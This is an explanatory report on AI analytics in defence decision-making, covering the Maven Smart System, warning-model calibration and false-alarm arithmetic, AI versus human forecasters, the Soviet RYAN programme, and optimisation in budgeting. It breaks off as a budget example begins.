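# AI analytics in defence policymaking: threat assessment, resource allocation, planning and human oversight

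## The decisions, the software and the forms of human oversight

Defence ministries and armed forces use AI analytics to assess threats, allocate money and supplies, and prepare military plans. These analytics include statistical models, optimisation software and language models, which are trained on text and write answers and summaries in response to instructions. Most of this software is used for decision support, meaning that it analyses data and recommends or ranks options, and a person makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when developers built them from intricate decision trees and gradually added expert knowledge. Developers now mostly train systems on large amounts of data, from which the systems learn patterns that nobody wrote down. The paper's title is a criticism of how vague the term "AI" is. An objection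 to a face-recognition tool may not apply to a supply-planning tool, so it helps to specify the software and the decision it supports.

### Warnings, plans and budgets

A warning is a judgement that an attack or crisis may come within days to months. A minister who hears in January that a neighbour's army may cross the border in February has time to evacuate an embassy or move an air-defence battery. An operational plan covers weeks to months and sets out which units go where, in what order and with what fuel. Budgets cover years. The Pentagon (the US defence department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) turns strategy into spending through a process called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE), and sets out its funding and forces five years ahead.

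The time horizon of a decision largely determines how soon anyone learns that the software was wrong. Events show whether a warning was right within weeks or months, but if the warning prompts a strong defence, that defence may deter the attack, and then nobody can be sure. A plan is really tested only if someone carries it out. A bad budget model can stay in use for several budget cycles before a war reveals the shortage of munitions.

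Mistakes in one of the three also carry over to the others. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that the department had underestimated how long wars would last. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley wanted supply data going back to the earliest suppliers, to show what the department should do today to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. A planner's guess about the length of a war therefore determines what the department buys long before the war starts.

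### Four kinds of analytics

A hypothetical depot holds 400 air-defence missiles. A descriptive tool shows that units fired 12 a day last month, a rate at which the stock would last 33 days. A predictive model uses the enemy's drone production and data from earlier months to estimate that units will fire 16 a day next month, at which rate the stock would last only 25 days. An optimisation model finds the choice that scores highest on a stated objective within stated limits. Here it uses the estimate of 16 a day, the number of lorries and each city's needs to find the delivery schedule that leaves the fewest attacks unopposed. A language model then writes the two-page memo for the minister.

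If the true rate turns out to be 20 a day, the stock will last 20 days and the schedule will have been optimised for the wrong rate. The optimisation model cannot detect this error because it takes the forecast as given, and the memo will read just as smoothly whether the forecast is right or wrong.

Each kind is in current use. CDAO's *Analytic Tools*, a page by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, lists a descriptive tool called Pulse, a set of performance measures that senior leaders use to monitor how the department is doing against its priorities. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built predictive tools during the 2026 Iran war that combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026).

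The optimising example comes from Havoc, which makes software for drones that work together, and Rune Technologies, which makes software for managing supplies. In August 2026 they ran an autonomous resupply mission during an exercise at Fort Hood, Texas. In a statement quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, they claim that their combined product can "optimize supply routing in contested and denied environments". A buyer would want to compare its routes with those a human planner would have chosen, but the statement includes no such comparison.

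Text generation has spread fastest, probably because it needs the least preparation. Pentagon officials have boasted of using it to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). At Transportation Command, a tool summarises the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds. The command's chief data and AI officer said the job used to take four to five person-hours. He may well be right, but The Vanguard USA found no independent check of the time saved and no public comparison of errors in the old and new summaries.

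### From a satellite image to a minister's desk

Suppose 40 army lorries park near a border, and a ministry has set its software to raise an alert when the count there passes 35.

The first step is collecting data, which may be incomplete. If trees hide four of 40 lorries from a satellite, its image shows only 36. An adversary can deliberately add to the error by using decoys or tampering with the data. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) lists data "poisoning" among the expected attacks.

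Next, an image-recognition model searches the picture. It finds 30 of the 36 lorries and mistakes two farm vehicles for military ones, so its total count is 32. Such models do worst on scenes unlike those in their training images. The training images for Maven, the US system described below, were weighted towards deserts, and its success rate dropped in other terrain.

The software then combines the count with other material, such as intercepted radio traffic and social media posts. This step can introduce a new error if two reports based on the same source look like independent confirmation.

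Because 32 is below the alert threshold of 35, the software then raises no alert and displays an unremarkable symbol on the map. Whoever chose that threshold made a judgement about danger, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Wood and colleagues describe how Palantir, the US data-analysis company, promotes its MetaConstellation product by claiming that users can define their own triggers for automatic notifications.

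The analyst on duty works through the alerts and never opens the image. Researchers call this automation bias. The term covers both following a machine's wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as happens here. The minister reads "no significant change" and decides to do nothing. No one orders a second satellite pass, so the error goes uncorrected.

No stage failed badly. The model found five of every six visible lorries, the rule worked as written, and a trained person was on duty throughout. Someone with the time and access to check the original picture would have saved the warning. A final sign-off would not have helped, because the signatory would have seen the same map, which showed nothing unusual.

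Even an accurate display can mislead by how it arranges information, and a system that ranks options has already framed the choice. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, the well-documented tendency of people to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, correct, overrule or stop an AI system and answer for its use. It comes in three basic forms.

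- **Approving each output.** Nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. An analyst confirms every lorry before it enters the count. Military writers often call this having a human "in the loop".
- **Monitoring with power to intervene.** The software runs on its own while a person watches and can stop or correct it, as when an officer supervises a supply forecast that updates every hour. The usual label is "on the loop".
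- **Setting limits and auditing afterwards.** Officials decide beforehand which data and tasks the software may handle, let it work, and later examine records of what it did.

Approval catches individual errors if the reviewer has time and some information from sources other than the machine. Monitoring works only if someone notices trouble early enough and the stop control works. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer would see, such as a model repeatedly missing vehicles under trees, but it comes too late to change decisions already made.

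The UK Ministry of Defence uses a finer, five-step scale, from equipment that a person operates to "highly autonomous" systems that make independent decisions within goals set by humans. It bases the appropriate level of oversight on each system's design, mission and setting instead of fixing one level for all systems. However, it has committed to keeping human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever AI the country uses in its strategic systems.

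A large platform usually combines several forms of oversight, and the strictest tends to get the publicity. US officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, reading one day's pages would take 200,000 hours, or 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. So a commander may approve all the final recommendations while nobody approves the millions of small extractions behind them, which can feasibly be overseen only through limits and audits.

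### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to build software that would detect, tag and track objects in images and video from surveillance aircraft and satellites. Google declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the large part the Army's 18th Airborne Corps played in turning the project into a tool that headquarters could use.

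The current system combines object detections from drone video and satellite imagery with troop records, logistics and supply-chain data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The government owns the platform and contractors operate it. Users can identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results on one screen, and commanders did so at great speed in the Iran war. Terrill notes that the Marine Corps has also replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, so units' reports on their own condition now start as data in the system.

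Palantir's first contract for the Smart System, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years. It initially covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

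On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a memo to make Maven a "program of record", which brings a dedicated budget line and a place in the five-year spending plan. He also moved its administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the new status made bureaucratic sense because the armed services organise training and maintenance only once a programme is official. But she also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and she wondered whether the change would stifle it. A former senior defence official worried that the Pentagon could be locked into one company's product for a decade. Both spoke to DefenseScoop for *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’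 for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders.

It is unclear from public reporting whether the permanent status took effect by Feinberg's deadline, the end of the fiscal year on 30 September 2026. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had directed. Nearly three weeks after it, Vincent described Maven's growing role without reporting that the transition was complete. The term "programme of record" is also ambiguous here, because Palantir says that an earlier part of Maven became one under the imagery agency in 2023.

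The budget request included more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The programme containing that item was due to spend about $240 million the year before. By 10 November Congress had not passed the defence budget, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Stopgap laws generally hold spending near the previous year's level, so the new status may have brought little new money so far.

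Maven's spread into office work is clearer, at least in outline. In September 2026 Stanley said that the department kept finding new uses for it, including logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), which relayed Croxton's (2026) report *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He added that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. These remarks do not show how far each new use has progressed. Another official put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January.

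All of these figures come from people who run the system or sell it, and they measure size and speed. Public evidence on accuracy is thin. In test figures reported in the press, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Those figures describe object recognition in an earlier version and may be well out of date. The Pentagon inspector general's later report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified, and so is its one recommendation, which remains open.

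The Pentagon also has an office for testing equipment under realistic conditions, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The contents pages of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) list an older command-and-control system among the department-wide programmes, but do not list Maven there or among the Army's programmes. Testers may still have tested Maven under another heading or in secret. But the budget documents list "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" among the things that the 2027 money would establish. Outsiders therefore have no current error rate for Maven, the most widely used system of its kind in the US military.

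### GenAI.mil and systems outside the United States

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the department added versions of Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The department intends the ChatGPT version for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026). All three models are cleared for information up to the sensitive but unclassified level, so a planner using them on a war plan has to leave out the classified parts.

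About 1.7 million people had used the portal by the end of August. Three weeks later, an official claimed that more than 2 million had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Use may have jumped when the new models arrived, or the two figures may count different things. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told the whole workforce to use the portal daily, so a high count is weak evidence that people find the answers good.

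NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. The British Army first tried AI on an operation in May 2021, when soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning tool to process data on terrain and surroundings during Exercise Spring Storm. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that the tool cut planning time significantly and produced results at least as good as the human team's. The ministry gives no figures and does not say who judged the quality.

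Ukraine's forces use Delta, a home-grown system that puts drone video, satellite images and field reports on a shared map. The US company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its face-recognition service, which the company says draws on 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues call the service's reliability unclear. China's People's Liberation Army has made AI-assisted command a central aim of its modernisation, under the name "intelligentised" warfare, but it publishes too little about the systems it has fielded for outsiders to judge how well they work.

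## Assessing a threat with warning models

A threat assessment is a judgement of what an adversary can do, what it intends, and how likely and how harmful an attack would be. Warning models help mainly to estimate the likelihood of an attack. They turn observable signs, which analysts call indicators, into an alarm or a probability that an event will happen within a certain time.

Software is much better at finding things that already exist than at forecasting what an adversary will choose to do. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, describe a model that searched satellite images of 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched the 90 per cent accuracy of human analysts and worked 80 times faster. Another image can usually confirm whether a missile site is there. An attack next month is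 harder to predict because it may be only one of several plans, and the adversary's government may not have decided yet. In January 2022, Western governments broadly agreed about the Russian troops around Ukraine but disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Blanchard and Taddeo found most commentators pessimistic about predicting individual events such as terrorist attacks, although their paper predates the current generation of AI forecasters.

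### Building a model and checking it

The first step is to define the event and the time window precisely enough that nobody can dispute afterwards whether the forecast was right. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) defines escalation as deaths in a conflict over the next 14 days exceeding 130 per cent of the recent two-week baseline. Deaths passed that threshold in 21 per cent of its 310 test cases, which came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Under this definition, a rise from 10 deaths to 14 counts as escalation, but a steady 1,000 deaths a fortnight does not. A ministry worried about invasion would need to forecast a different and much rarer event, so it would have far fewer past cases to learn from.

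The next step is to choose indicators that are common before attacks, uncommon at other times, and ideally hard to fake. Field hospitals near a border are probably better evidence than angry speeches, which are easy to make and may be aimed at voters.

The analyst then fits or prompts a model. Fitting means finding the indicator weights that best reproduce what happened in past cases. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, adds up the weighted indicators and converts the total into a probability. Prompting means giving a language model the question, perhaps with some evidence, and asking for a probability. This takes minutes and needs no table of past wars, but the analyst has no reason yet to believe that events the model rates at 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time.

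Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives 200 months a 10 per cent chance of attack, about 20 of them should contain one. A useful model should also give higher probabilities before attacks than before quiet months. A model that repeats the historical average every month is well calibrated but gives the minister no new information.

Both checks need cases that the model has not seen. Researchers commonly fit a model to earlier years and test it on later ones. This is harder with language models because their training text may describe the outcomes. The forum post *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* cites this leakage as a reason to distrust papers in which language models beat top forecasters on questions already resolved. It is safer to record the forecasts before the outcomes are known and score them afterwards.

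Testing a warning model on one border can take a long time. If attacks occur in 0.5 per cent of months, the border will have about one attack every 17 years. Testers therefore pool data from many borders, assuming that signs of war in Korea resemble signs of war in Kashmir.

A model's raw output may not be a real probability, so stating the uncertainty is a separate step. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, fitted a logistic regression that gave extra weight to the rarer escalation cases so that the quiet ones would not dominate the fit. This is common practice and fine for raising alarms. But escalations made up only about 18 per cent of the training cases, so an output of 50 per cent should correspond to a real chance of roughly 18 per cent, and someone has to convert the figure before it reaches a minister.

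### What an alarm means and when to act on it

Suppose that attacks occur in 0.5 per cent of months. A model flags 90 per cent of the months in which an attack is coming and 5 per cent of quiet months. If a ministry watches 100 borders for 200 months each, it will see 20,000 border-months, of which 100 contain attacks. The model flags 90 of those and 995 of the 19,900 quiet months, so only 90 of its 1,085 alarms, or 8.3 per cent, precede an attack.

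| What the ministry sees | Attack months | Quiet months | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 | 995 | 8.3% |
| Alarms from two independent models | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
| Two alarms, the second a copy of the first | 90 | 995 | 8.3% |
| No alarm from one model | 10 | 18,905 | 0.05% |

A second model of the same quality would flag 81 of the 90 real cases and about 50 of the 995 false ones, so when both models raise an alarm, the chance of attack is about 62 per cent. This figure assumes that the second model makes its mistakes in different months from the first. If both use the same news feed and the feed is wrong, both will be wrong, and the second alarm may add nothing. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance of attack after two alarms is only about 14 per cent.

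Whether an 8.3 per cent chance of attack justifies a precaution depends on the precaution's cost and the losses it would avert. Suppose it costs 20 million and would avert 400 million of losses if the attack came. It is then worth taking if the chance of attack is above 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of 400 million is 20 million. The chance after a single alarm exceeds this threshold, so the ministry should act on such an alarm even though about eleven in twelve will be false.

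Waiting for a second independent alarm would be better still if it came in time. Acting on every first alarm would cost 21.7 billion over the 20,000 border-months and avert 36 billion in losses. Acting only after a second alarm would cost about 2.6 billion and avert 32.4 billion, roughly doubling the net gain.

The threshold depends on figures that no warning model supplies. If the precaution averts losses of only 200 million, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and a single alarm no longer justifies the precaution. The 400 million may also include a value for lives, and what to count is a political judgement. Repeated false alarms do further harm if people stop obeying evacuation orders.

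In this calculation, the chance of attack is fixed whatever the ministry does. That assumption is reasonable for a storm, but an adversary can see air-defence batteries moving towards the border and may conclude that it is about to be attacked itself.

Suppose an attack would cost 1,000 million, and a precautionary deployment costing 20 million would avert 400 million of that. If the chance of attack is 8.3 per cent and the ministry does nothing, its expected loss is 83 million. If it deploys and the adversary does not react, it pays 20 million and faces an 8.3 per cent chance of losing 600 million, for an expected total of about 70 million. But if the deployment frightens the adversary and raises the chance of attack to 15 per cent, the total becomes 110 million, which is worse than doing nothing. A rise to just over 10.5 per cent would be enough to cancel the gain. If the deployment instead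 deters the adversary and cuts the chance to 2 per cent, the total falls to 32 million. The ministry therefore needs a forecast of what the adversary will do if it deploys, and an ordinary warning model does not provide one.

### The record of conflict-forecasting systems

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) began in 2007 as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its software coded news stories into records of who had done what to whom, and models used the records to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic violence, and domestic and international crises. DARPA wanted forecasts that were right at least 80 per cent of the time. Sean O'Brien, who managed the project, reported in 2010 that one team had met the target in a test on Asian and Pacific countries.

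An accuracy figure like that is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events. In the worked example above, the model is right in about 95 per cent of months. A model that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.5 per cent of months but miss every attack. Buyers should ask what share of attacks a system catches and what share of its alarms are right.

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the best-known public system today, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). Its first prediction competition asked teams to forecast changes in violence in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021, and a simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) set up a harder contest with researchers from about 20 institutions. It asked for the number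 of deaths in each country and month, along with the uncertainty of each forecast. A forecast of 50 deaths could have a range of 40 to 60 or of 0 to 500, and an aid agency or army would prepare differently for each.

According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry in a forecasting competition, teams had to submit forecasts by the end of June 2024 for the following twelve months. The organisers stored the forecasts until the outcomes were known. Because teams submitted before the events happened, the outcomes could not leak into their models, which makes this a better test than most vendors offer.

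Even a respected system like VIEWS can overpredict. For the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, it forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only 7 squares reached that level, so at most 7 of its 19 warnings were right. The forecast closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. This example may not be typical, because it comes from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a rival model that flagged 8 squares. But any system that relies heavily on recent violence risks the same blurring. Such a system looks good most of the time because wars tend to continue where they already are, but it will have little to go on when violence is about to break out on a quiet border.

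Nemkova's test covered 660 country-months in 22 countries. Deaths rose more than 30 per cent above the recent baseline in 132 of those country-months. The logistic regression used eleven facts about recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they had risen in the last fortnight, but not the country's name. Its published scores imply that it raised about 256 alarms and correctly flagged 78 of the 132 escalations. About seven in ten alarms were therefore false, even though escalation was 40 times as common in this test as attacks are in the worked example.

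Two language models did worse overall. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries that receive the least English-language coverage per violent event, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland and missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. In these groups, the model's answer for each country was the same every month.

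Both models are now old, and in the main test they received only a country's name and the dates, so current systems with access to the news may behave differently. But extra information did not fix the poor performance of these two. When Nemkova added the previous three months' event counts, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.333 to 0.168 on F1, a measure that combines the share of escalations caught with the share of alarms that were right. The regression scored 0.402.

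### AI against human forecasters

Newer AI forecasters do far better, though mostly on other kinds of question. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup open to both people and AI systems. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system came from Jeffrey Liang, who estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it. However, the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

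*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports Metaculus's latest direct comparison of its professional forecasters with AI systems. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 93.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.935), so the result is effectively a draw. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points, so combining forecasts helps only if most of them are good.

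In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Many probably did better than them on questions generated from existing data series, including ACLED, a database of political violence. Of these comparisons, the one on data-series questions is closest to a defence ministry's work. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them.

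Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It also cited the large leads that Metaculus's professional forecasters had held over AI. That argument was fair for 2025, but Wilson's 2026 results have made it out of date.

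Good Judgment's most useful objection for a ministry is that a model may copy the market prices it is shown. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been given, where 1 would be a perfect match. If an agency buys forecasts from two companies whose systems both rely on the same market, it is in effect paying twice for one warning.

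Many routine defence questions resemble the ones in these contests, such as whether a government will fall before June or a strait will reopen to tankers this month. The answer becomes clear within months, public sources help, and similar events have happened before. AI systems can search those sources very widely. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes the company's system reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. A superforecaster team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. Mantic, another such company, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, which does not specify the work.

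Forecasting a surprise attack differs from forecasting the price of oil, as entrants in the Metaculus Cup did. Surprise attacks are rare, and the attacker hides the relevant facts and may know what the forecaster looks at.

The contests also do not cover what the adversary will do if the ministry takes the precaution, which the threshold calculation requires. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that AI was improving but still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead. Wars may be more common after mobilisations because governments mobilise when they already expect war, so a minister cannot tell from that pattern whether mobilising would cause one.

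### Deception, changed conditions and circular reporting

The 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate in the worked example came from past cases, and an adversary can try to change them. If it learns which signs the model uses and hides enough of them to cut the detection rate to 45 per cent, an alarm means only a 4.3 per cent chance of attack, which is below the threshold for acting. An adversary can also produce the signs without attacking. Egypt's army exercised repeatedly near the Suez Canal before October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. A model trained on the earlier exercises might well have produced the same error, because they had all ended peacefully.

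Conditions can also change without any deception. Suppose a neighbour starts holding large exercises every spring, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. An alarm then means a 2.9 per cent chance of attack, although the software is the same. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, cites research in which 91 per cent of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from the training data. So analysts need to recheck calibration regularly, which is difficult when attacks are so rare.

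Software can also worsen circular reporting, in which analysts mistake one source for several, by influencing what people collect next. Hughes and colleagues describe a loop in which a biased model leads an agency to gather similarly biased data, which then raises the model's confidence because it fits the model.

### The Soviet RYAN programme

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a loop of this kind that relied mostly on people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced that the KGB and Soviet military intelligence would together run an operation to detect a surprise strike in advance. It was called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise invasion in June 1941, and NATO was planning to put Pershing II missiles in West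 Germany, where they could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

The programme included a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a 1990 report declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic measures into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet analysts thought that a score of 60 would keep the country safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The score was a proxy, a countable measure used in place of what the leaders wanted to know. It could show that the Soviet Union was weakening relative to the United States, but it contained very little information about whether Washington wanted a war.

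The other part was a list of indicators for officers abroad. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published many of Moscow's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. In February 1983 Moscow told the London station to watch for unusual numbers of lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to monitor blood donation and the price paid for blood, although British donors were not paid. Offices stay lit at night for many ordinary reasons. The programme's managers seem to have made little effort to find out how often these signs appeared in normal months, and without that figure nobody could judge how seriously to take an alarm.

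According to Gordievsky, officers in London were more sceptical than their superiors but sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow had demanded them. Moscow took the reports as evidence that its fears were justified and asked for more. The stations reporting lit windows were all working from the same instructions, so they were not independent sources.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and Moscow sent stations abroad an urgent message that wrongly reported an alert at US bases. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert. If his commander had raised it, RYAN's collectors would have had a genuine warning sign to report.

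The advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. Some historians disagree, including Simon Miles, who has argued that Soviet leaders did not expect Able Archer to turn into an attack. There is much stronger evidence that RYAN collected information badly than that it nearly caused a war.

### Telling a minister how uncertain the analysis is

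Britain rewrote its rules for expressing uncertainty after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lord Butler's official review found that key assessments of Iraq's weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. UK analysts now use a standard scale called the Probability Yardstick and separately rate their confidence in the evidence.

On the yardstick, "remote chance" covers probabilities up to about 5 per cent and "highly unlikely" covers about 10 to 20 per cent. The 8.3 per cent from a single alarm falls between them. Either phrase would probably lead a minister to do nothing, although the calculation above favours taking the precaution. Giving the minister both the number and the threshold would help.

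AI adds the problem of explaining how far to trust the model. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned Hughes and colleagues to study this in 2023. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented AI findings about a threat to an election.

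The officials examined AI findings much more sceptically than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes, which broadly matches the difference between detection and forecasting. They would use an AI finding to start an investigation, but wanted support from sources they could interpret before taking serious action. Given the arithmetic above, this was sensible, provided that the supporting source did not rely on the same data as the model.

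Technical detail helped some of them and shut out others. Officials with more expertise led the discussion, and one participant said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a main assessment that anyone can understand, with technical annexes for those who want them and short optional briefings just before major decisions. They do not think every use of AI needs a label. One interviewee worried that describing a tool in detail would lead ministers to give its output too much weight. (How people respond to machine advice more generally is a large subject of its own.)

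They also propose that analysts reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating that would influence the wording of the assessment. Busy ministers would probably welcome this rating, but it could easily mislead them. The model in the worked example detects 90 per cent of attacks and might perform identically every year, so it could receive a high rating even though eleven of its twelve alarms were false. The analysts' starting measures would include precision, the share of alarms that are right, and this is the most important one to keep when simplifying.

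The study is good evidence of what senior officials wanted in early 2024, when most had little experience with AI. The exercise did not test whether annexes, briefings or a single rating led to better decisions, and the officials knew researchers were watching them. A stronger test would give one group of officials the rating and another the raw count of true and false alarms, and compare their decisions.

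## Allocating money, stocks and maintenance

Threat assessments influence what a country buys, but slowly. Officials who began planning the Pentagon's fiscal 2029 budget in late 2026 were choosing forces for a year that starts in October 2028, and some of the equipment will arrive long after that. They use analytics at every step of the Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE) process.

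| Step | What officials decide | Where analytics help |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which wars to prepare for and which risks to accept | Simulating wars and estimating the munitions each would use |
| Programming | What each service gets over the next five years | Forecasting costs and ranking programmes |
| Budgeting | How much to request from Congress for the first year | Checking prices and spotting programmes that could not spend the money in time |
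| Execution | How to spend what Congress approves | Finding unspent funds, tracking stocks and predicting part failures |

Congress votes between budgeting and execution, and it can change any item whatever the analysis recommended.

Most public evidence concerns execution, where the software mainly counts things. Ranking programmes involves far larger sums, but there is much less evidence about how well it works.

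### McNamara's systems analysis

Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford, introduced the process in 1961 when he became defence secretary. The Pentagon added "execution" to the name in 2003. Before McNamara, each armed service received a fairly steady share of the budget and largely decided how to spend it. The resulting plans did not fit together. The Army prepared for long wars overseas and would have needed the Air Force to fly many of its soldiers there, but the Air Force gave priority to nuclear bombers.

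McNamara's comptroller, the economist Charles Hitch, grouped spending by purpose instead of by service. He put bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles in one group because all three could destroy the same Soviet targets. Analysts under Alain Enthoven then compared what extra money would buy in each. In one of their best-known calculations, they found that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76 per cent of Soviet industry, and that doubling the number to 800 would raise this only to about 77 per cent, although it would kill many more people.

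I think this remains the best argument for analytics in budgeting.

A service has little reason to report that another service's weapon would do its job more cheaply, and when each service gets a fixed share of the budget, no one has to make the comparison. Opponents can also attack the specific assumptions in a written analysis.

The method had expensive failures too. McNamara made the Air Force and Navy develop a single aircraft, the TFX, because sharing parts looked cheaper. The Navy's version grew too heavy for carrier operations, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1968. Analysts could estimate the savings from shared parts fairly easily, but the cost of designing one aircraft for two jobs was much harder to foresee. McNamara's reliance on numbers in Vietnam damaged the method's reputation even more.

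### Choosing purchases with an optimisation model

An optimisation model for a budget needs a list of possible purchases, the cost and value of each, and a spending limit. If a ministry is preparing for two possible wars, X and Y, the model solves this problem:

maximise the sum of xᵢ × [p × Xᵢ + (1 − p) × Yᵢ]

subject to the sum of xᵢ × cᵢ ≤ B

Here xᵢ is 1 if the ministry buys item i and 0 if it does not. The item costs cᵢ and is worth Xᵢ points in war X and Yᵢ points in war Y. B is the budget, and p, between 0 and 1, is the weight on war X.

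Take a budget of 100 million and three possible purchases:

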